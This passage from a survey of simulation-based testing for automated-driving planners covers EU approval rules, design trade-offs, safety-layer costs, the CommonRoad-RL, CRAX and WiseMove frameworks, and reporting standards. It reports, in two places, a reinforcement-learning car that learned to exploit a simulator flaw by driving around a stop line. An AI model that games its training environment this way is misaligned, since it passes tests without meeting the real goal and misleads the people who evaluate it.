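European Union law already contains detailed criteria. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission last amended in March 2026, applies to fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. The 2022 text judges a simulation by its capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Among other things, the manufacturer has to:

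- compare the simulation with real measurements, for example of detection rates, speeds and the moment when braking begins;
- justify why the remaining difference between simulation and reality is acceptable for the test;
- find out which parameters affect the results most;
- estimate how uncertainty in the data and models affects the results, and add safety margins where necessary.

The regulation lets manufacturers validate models of the sensors, the vehicle and the environment separately or together. These models correspond to the first three parts of the transfer gap, since the environment model includes interaction with other road users. For the fourth part, the regulation calls for tests of how the vehicle responds to national traffic rules, including temporary signs at roadworks.

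Suppose a simulated car brakes from 15 m/s to a stop in 14.1 m, and track tests show real braking distances up to 5 per cent longer. The real car may then need another 0.7 m, so the manufacturer might add a safety margin and count a simulated run as a success only if the car stops at least 0.7 m short of a pedestrian. A more accurate simulator needs a smaller margin, so the manufacturer has to discard fewer runs in which the simulated car stopped in time.

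The regulation sets no general figure for how closely a simulation must match reality. The manufacturer chooses the measures and thresholds, while the approval authority assesses the documentation and may carry out its own physical tests. The rules can therefore accommodate many kinds of simulator, but much depends on how critically the authority examines the manufacturer's choices.

These criteria apply to simulators that supply evidence for approval, not to those used only for training. A developer could therefore train a planner among Gigaflow's rectangles and validate it in a more realistic simulator. Using one simulator for both would be risky with reinforcement learning because a policy may learn to exploit a flaw in its simulator, as the Tartu car did when it drove around the stop line. The policy will then do well in every test that contains the same flaw.

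Regulators are still working out the details. In November 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published a standard for showing that virtual test results are trustworthy (Highways News, *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*). For camera-based planners, a credible simulator also has to produce images that affect the network the same way real ones do. Systems that compute a trajectory directly from sensor data are on the agenda for further UN talks on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

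## What a research framework should let its users vary and report

WiseMove, Gigaflow and the Aachen planner differ in their actions, traffic, safety checks and hardware, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of any single choice. A research framework can isolate that effect if users can change one choice, keep the others fixed and retrain the planner.

### Five design choices

| Choice | What it gains | What it costs |
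|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvres instead of direct control | Scalability: fewer decisions to learn and check | Functionality: the car can do only what the manoeuvres provide for |
| Exact instead of noisy observations | Scalability: faster simulation and easier learning | Safety where sensors make errors |
| One traffic model instead of several | Scalability: less to build and run | Safety in other kinds of traffic |
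| Less frequent verification | Scalability: fewer checks | Functionality: each plan has to stay safe for longer |
| A faster, simpler simulator | Scalability, and often functionality through more practice | Safety in situations the simulator leaves out |

A short list of manoeuvres makes verification manageable because a safety layer can check every one. The Aachen planner of Krasowski and colleagues has 63 regular actions, each of which can be combined with either of two fail-safe manoeuvres, so each decision requires at most 126 checks. On a single-lane road with only one way to go, only the seven accelerations are relevant, which reduces the maximum to 14 checks. Continuous control has no such list, so a safety layer can't check every possible action individually.

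Fast simulators usually give the policy a perfect view of its surroundings. *Pictura* (2026) points out that few or no on-board sensors could supply the information that self-play policies receive. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) reports that PufferDrive and nuPlan assume full observability, while Waymax can hide road users that other objects block from view. A policy that always has a full view never needs to slow down in case a parked lorry is hiding a pedestrian.

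Distelzweig and colleagues also tested how much the choice of traffic matters. They trained planners by self-play in PufferDrive for 100 billion steps and tested them on 1,000 interactive scenes from Waymo's recordings. The planners caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of themselves. Their collision rate was about ten times as high in Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) traffic, and further training did not steadily reduce it. The researchers conclude that the planners overfitted to the traffic they had trained in.

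Their overall scores support this conclusion less clearly. The learned planner's score fell by 22 per cent when IDM vehicles replaced the self-play traffic, but the score of the rule-based PDM-Closed, which was not trained in any traffic, fell too, by 17 per cent. The self-play traffic may simply have been easier to drive in. A framework therefore needs several traffic models and at least one planner that was not trained in any of them.

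Verification frequency involves a trade-off even if every check is correct. The Aachen program normally checks a new plan every 0.4 seconds, or every ten simulator steps. Checking every 0.8 seconds would halve the number of checks. But at the assumed maximum acceleration, another vehicle could then be 2.56 m from its expected position by the next check, instead of 0.64 m, so the ego vehicle would find fewer usable gaps.

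Simulators are often fast because of what they omit. PufferDrive runs about 9,000 times as many steps per second as nuPlan, but Distelzweig and colleagues' benchmark has no traffic lights or stop signs yet, so training in it cannot show whether a planner stops at red lights. Its pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded paths.

### What verification would cost at Gigaflow's scale

Krasowski and colleagues trained each masked planner for 500,000 steps in about 24 hours on one processor thread, or roughly six steps a second. Gigaflow processes 4.4 billion steps an hour on eight GPUs, which is about 200,000 times as fast. Each step covers 0.3 seconds, so that rate is consistent with the 42 years of simulated driving per hour that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report.

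A step in Gigaflow is not equivalent to a step in the Aachen program. Gigaflow's policy controls every moving road user, so one moment in one simulated world can produce up to 150 steps. The Aachen program gets experience only from the ego vehicle. It also works with real intersections and converts each action into a detailed trajectory.

A third experiment helps to separate the training time added by the safety layer from the effects of other differences. In *CommonRoad-RL*, Wang, Krasowski and Althoff present the toolbox on which the Aachen experiment was later based. They trained motorway planners without a safety layer on the same model of processor, and a million steps took about 2,000 seconds on 32 threads.

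| Training run | Hardware | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Aachen planner with safety layer | 1 thread | 6 |
| CommonRoad-RL without safety layer | 32 threads | 500 (16 per thread) |
| Gigaflow | 8 GPUs | 1.2 million |

Per thread, the planner without the safety layer trained about 2.7 times as fast as the one with it. Using 32 threads instead of one adds a factor of 32, and moving to Gigaflow's simulator and hardware adds a factor of about 2,400. The safety layer therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap in training speed. This breakdown is rough, because urban scenes take more work to simulate than motorways, and a thread may run faster alone than when competing with 31 others for memory.

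Like SanDRA's check, the layer would still be far too slow for Gigaflow. A step took about 0.17 seconds with the layer and 0.06 seconds without it. Adding the extra 0.11 seconds to each of Gigaflow's 1.2 million steps a second would occupy about 130,000 processor threads. If the Aachen program made only one check for every ten training steps, each check took about a second, and checking every Gigaflow step would occupy more than a million threads. Gigaflow's filter for uneventful driving would not help, because it discards a step only after the vehicle has acted, and a safety check has to come before the action.

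Running the checks on the GPUs might be more practical. The eight GPUs together would have to complete a check every 0.8 microseconds on average to keep the training time from more than doubling. The safe-distance formula might be fast enough, since it is simple arithmetic that a GPU can do for thousands of vehicles at once. Reachable sets on real road maps would be much harder to compute that quickly.

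### CommonRoad-RL

CommonRoad-RL builds a training environment from a configuration file with 60 adjustable settings. These settings determine what the policy observes, which actions it can take, how it earns rewards and when an episode ends. The toolbox works with all CommonRoad scenarios, which numbered more than 4,000 in 2021.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated it with PPO on 3,000 motorway scenarios from highD, changing one setting at a time:

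- **Reward.** One planner received rewards and penalties only for outcomes, such as reaching the goal or colliding. Another also received feedback at every step for approaching the goal, keeping a safe distance and staying in the centre of the lane. The planner with the simpler reward reached its goal more often and collided less. The researchers suspect that the additional terms needed better weights.
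- **Actions.** A planner with continuous control learned faster than one that chose from nine combinations of forward and sideways jerk. After 1.5 million steps, their results were similar.
- **Vehicle model.** A car modelled as a point that can accelerate in any direction did moderately better than one that has to steer. Some of the point's movements might be impossible for a real car.

The planners reached their goals in 40 to 85 per cent of scenarios, and the choice of reward made the largest difference. But Wang and colleagues compared only one trained planner per setting, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The action test also doesn't show whether manoeuvres are better than direct control, because choosing a jerk is not the same as choosing a manoeuvre.

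The outcome-only reward shows why designers need to be able to change these settings. It gives 50 points for reaching the goal and deducts 50 for a collision and 10 for running out of time. Ignoring discounting, a car that would otherwise run out of time has a higher expected reward if it drives on, provided the risk of a collision is below (50 + 10)/(50 + 50), or 60 per cent. The example on CommonRoad's package page deducts 100 points for a collision, which would lower this threshold to 40 per cent. Both thresholds are far too high for a real car, but a user can change the penalty in one line and measure the effect on the goal-reaching rate.

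The 2021 version of the package replayed fixed traffic. Wang and colleagues planned to add reactive traffic, safety layers and uncertain observations. The package can now test trained planners in reactive SUMO traffic.

### CRAX

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) addresses the speed problem for safe reinforcement learning in general. The benchmark has eight tasks for simulated robots, each with three difficulty levels. In one task, a robot pushes a block to a goal while avoiding hazards. In another, a humanoid walks under a speed limit. Every task has a reward and a separate cost, and a policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25.

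CRAX runs both the simulation and the training on one GPU. It reached about a million steps a second on two tasks and 340,000 on a third, between 25 and 180 times the highest speed of Safety-Gymnasium, an established benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. The full set of experiments took two weeks, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that it would have taken almost a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

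None of the seven safe learning algorithms compared was best on every task. PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit most often, in 96 per cent of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, but had the highest reward among the safe policies in only two. These percentages are sensitive to the exact limit. In the medium version of the block-pushing task, policies with costs of 25.2 and 279.7 count equally as unsafe.

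Ordinary training settings could also change the ranking. In the easiest block-pushing task, limiting PPO to smaller policy updates raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25 to 81, which moved it from well below a competing algorithm, FOCOPS, to well above it. A comparison can therefore be misleading if researchers tune only their own method.

CRAX has no driving tasks, so its rankings and speeds may not carry over to traffic. It also limits only the average cost and does not verify individual actions. Its results show that penalties and constraints can run at GPU speed, but not whether hard guarantees can.

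WiseMove is slower than CRAX but lets its users change parts of the planner that CRAX does not have:

| | WiseMove | CommonRoad-RL | CRAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Any set of manoeuvres, each with its own policy | Discrete jerk or continuous control, with several vehicle models | Movements of eight robot bodies |
| Observations | Exact state | Selected quantities, with nearby vehicles detected by lane or by simulated laser beams | Measurements or camera images |
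| Traffic | Programmed drivers, which users can replace | Recorded or simulated in advance | None |
| Safety | Logical rules and optional look-ahead search | Penalties and conditions for ending an episode | Cost limits and seven algorithms |
| High-level decisions | Learned, searched or written by hand | No separate level | No separate level |

In WiseMove, Lee and colleagues put the hierarchy of manoeuvres in a configuration file, so a user can replace one manoeuvre without rebuilding the planner. WiseMove is therefore the best of the three frameworks for studying how rules and manoeuvres interact, while CommonRoad-RL is better for comparing rewards and observations on recorded roads. None of the three papers describes a setting for how often a safety layer checks the planner's actions, so measuring the trade-offs of checking more or less often requires additional programming, as in the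 Aachen experiment.

### A reporting standard

Even a well-designed experiment can mislead readers if the report leaves out the wrong figure. Six items would prevent most of the misunderstandings that these studies invite:

| What to report | What a reader could wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|
| Goal-reaching rate beside collision rate | A car that mostly waits is a good driver |
| Interventions by the safety layer | The policy has learned to drive safely on its own |
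| Violations during training | The method is safe enough to train on a real car |
| Excluded scenarios | The results apply to the whole dataset |
| Variation across retrained policies | One lucky training run is evidence of a better method |
| Results with each component removed | The learned part earned a score that came from hand-written rules |

**Collisions and fault.** A collision rate also needs a definition of fault. In Distelzweig and colleagues' benchmark, a collision never counts against an ego vehicle that is standing still, so a car that stopped in the middle of a junction could keep a perfect collision record. Their overall score avoids rewarding this by giving no points unless the car also reaches its goal. Reports should give both the total number of collisions and the number the ego vehicle caused.

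**Interventions.** Action masking makes interventions harder to count because the policy can never choose a forbidden action. Researchers can instead report how many actions the mask removed and how often only the fail-safe manoeuvre remained. Krasowski and colleagues' program must have detected when only that manoeuvre remained, since it deducted 10 points each time, but their paper doesn't give the total. That number would help show whether the Aachen car waited because it had no alternative or because its policy selected waiting over other permitted actions.

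**Training violations.** Tomilin and colleagues measure these by how far the cost exceeded its limit:

violation = average over training of max(cost − limit, 0) / limit

If the limit is 25 and the cost is 50 for the first half of training and 20 for the second, the result is 0.5, because the safe second half does not offset the unsafe first half. In the humanoid's speed-limit task, the P3O algorithm exceeded the limit by more than 100 per cent on average during training, but its final policy complied.

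**Exclusions.** Leaving out scenarios can bias results in either direction. Distelzweig and colleagues removed scenes with fewer than three road users, which made their test harder, whereas Krasowski and colleagues removed scenes with unsafe starts, which made theirs easier. If a report gives the number of exclusions, readers can work out how much they could have changed the result. Suppose researchers remove 25 of 125 scenarios, and a planner reaches its goal in 80 of the remaining 100. Its success rate on all 125 would be between 64 per cent, if it failed in every excluded scenario, and 84 per cent, if it succeeded in all of them.

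**Retraining.** Tomilin and colleagues trained each algorithm 20 times on each of the eight easiest tasks to find out how many training runs a comparison needs. With two runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval was about ±90 per cent of the average score. It narrowed to ±40 per cent with three runs and ±22 per cent with five, then more slowly with further runs. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to have similar scores. A narrow interval from a few runs is therefore weak evidence that a method is reliable.

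Five runs are practical even for the slow Aachen planner, which would need five processor threads for a day at each junction. Five full Gigaflow runs would cost up to $40,000 by its developers' estimate, so repeating shorter runs may be more realistic.

Results with components removed matter for planners such as Distelzweig and colleagues' hybrid, which drives with the rule-based PDM-Closed and switches to a learned policy only when all of PDM-Closed's proposed trajectories score zero.

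| Test, with IDM traffic | Rules alone | Learned policy alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan Val14 | 92.1 | 67.2 | 92.5 |
| Interactive Waymo scenes | 24.0 | 46.7 | 48.5 |

On Val14, nearly all of the hybrid's score comes from the rules. In the interactive scenes, the learned policy by itself does almost as well as the hybrid. In either case, the hybrid's score alone would not show whether the rules or the learned policy was mainly responsible.

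### Can other researchers repeat the result?

Lee and colleagues released WiseMove's code with trained policies and commands for repeating their experiments. However, their instructions specify Python 3.6.8, and they obtained the reported results on Ubuntu 16.04. CommonRoad-RL's documentation specifies Python 3.7. The Python project no longer supports either version, and newer Python versions may not run the old machine-learning libraries that both frameworks need.

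Keeping copies of those libraries helps. WiseMove's installation script can use local copies instead of downloading them, and CommonRoad-RL can be installed in a Docker container, which packages a program with the software it needs. CommonRoad also provides two sets of trained planners for download, one from the original paper and one trained with newer code and the same settings. Comparing them can show whether a software update changed the results.

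Rewriting an experiment in newer software can change how quickly a policy learns. Tomilin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to run under the same speed limit in CRAX and in Safety-Gymnasium. Both versions reached a reward of about 3,000 with a cost close to the limit, but training took about 1.0 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. The two programs calculate contact with the ground differently and use different versions of PPO. A claim that one method learns twice as fast as another is therefore convincing only if both ran in the same software.

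Tests with human drivers are hard to repeat because nobody drives the same way twice. Bi and Wang's public simulator saves encounters that can be replayed, but this only partly solves the problem because the recorded driver no longer reacts.

Closed simulators are a bigger obstacle. Gigaflow is closed-source, according to Distelzweig and colleagues, so when Sisask and colleagues found that their car had learned to drive around stop lines, they could not run Gigaflow's code to check whether its policy would do the same.

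Public software now makes large experiments easier to repeat. Distelzweig and colleagues released their code, and each of their training runs took about 20 hours on eight GPUs for 100 billion steps, a tenth of the steps in a full Gigaflow run. Releasing a trained policy would be useful even if its simulator stayed closed, because other researchers could test the policy in traffic that its developers did not choose. Gigaflow's policy is small enough to make such tests easy.
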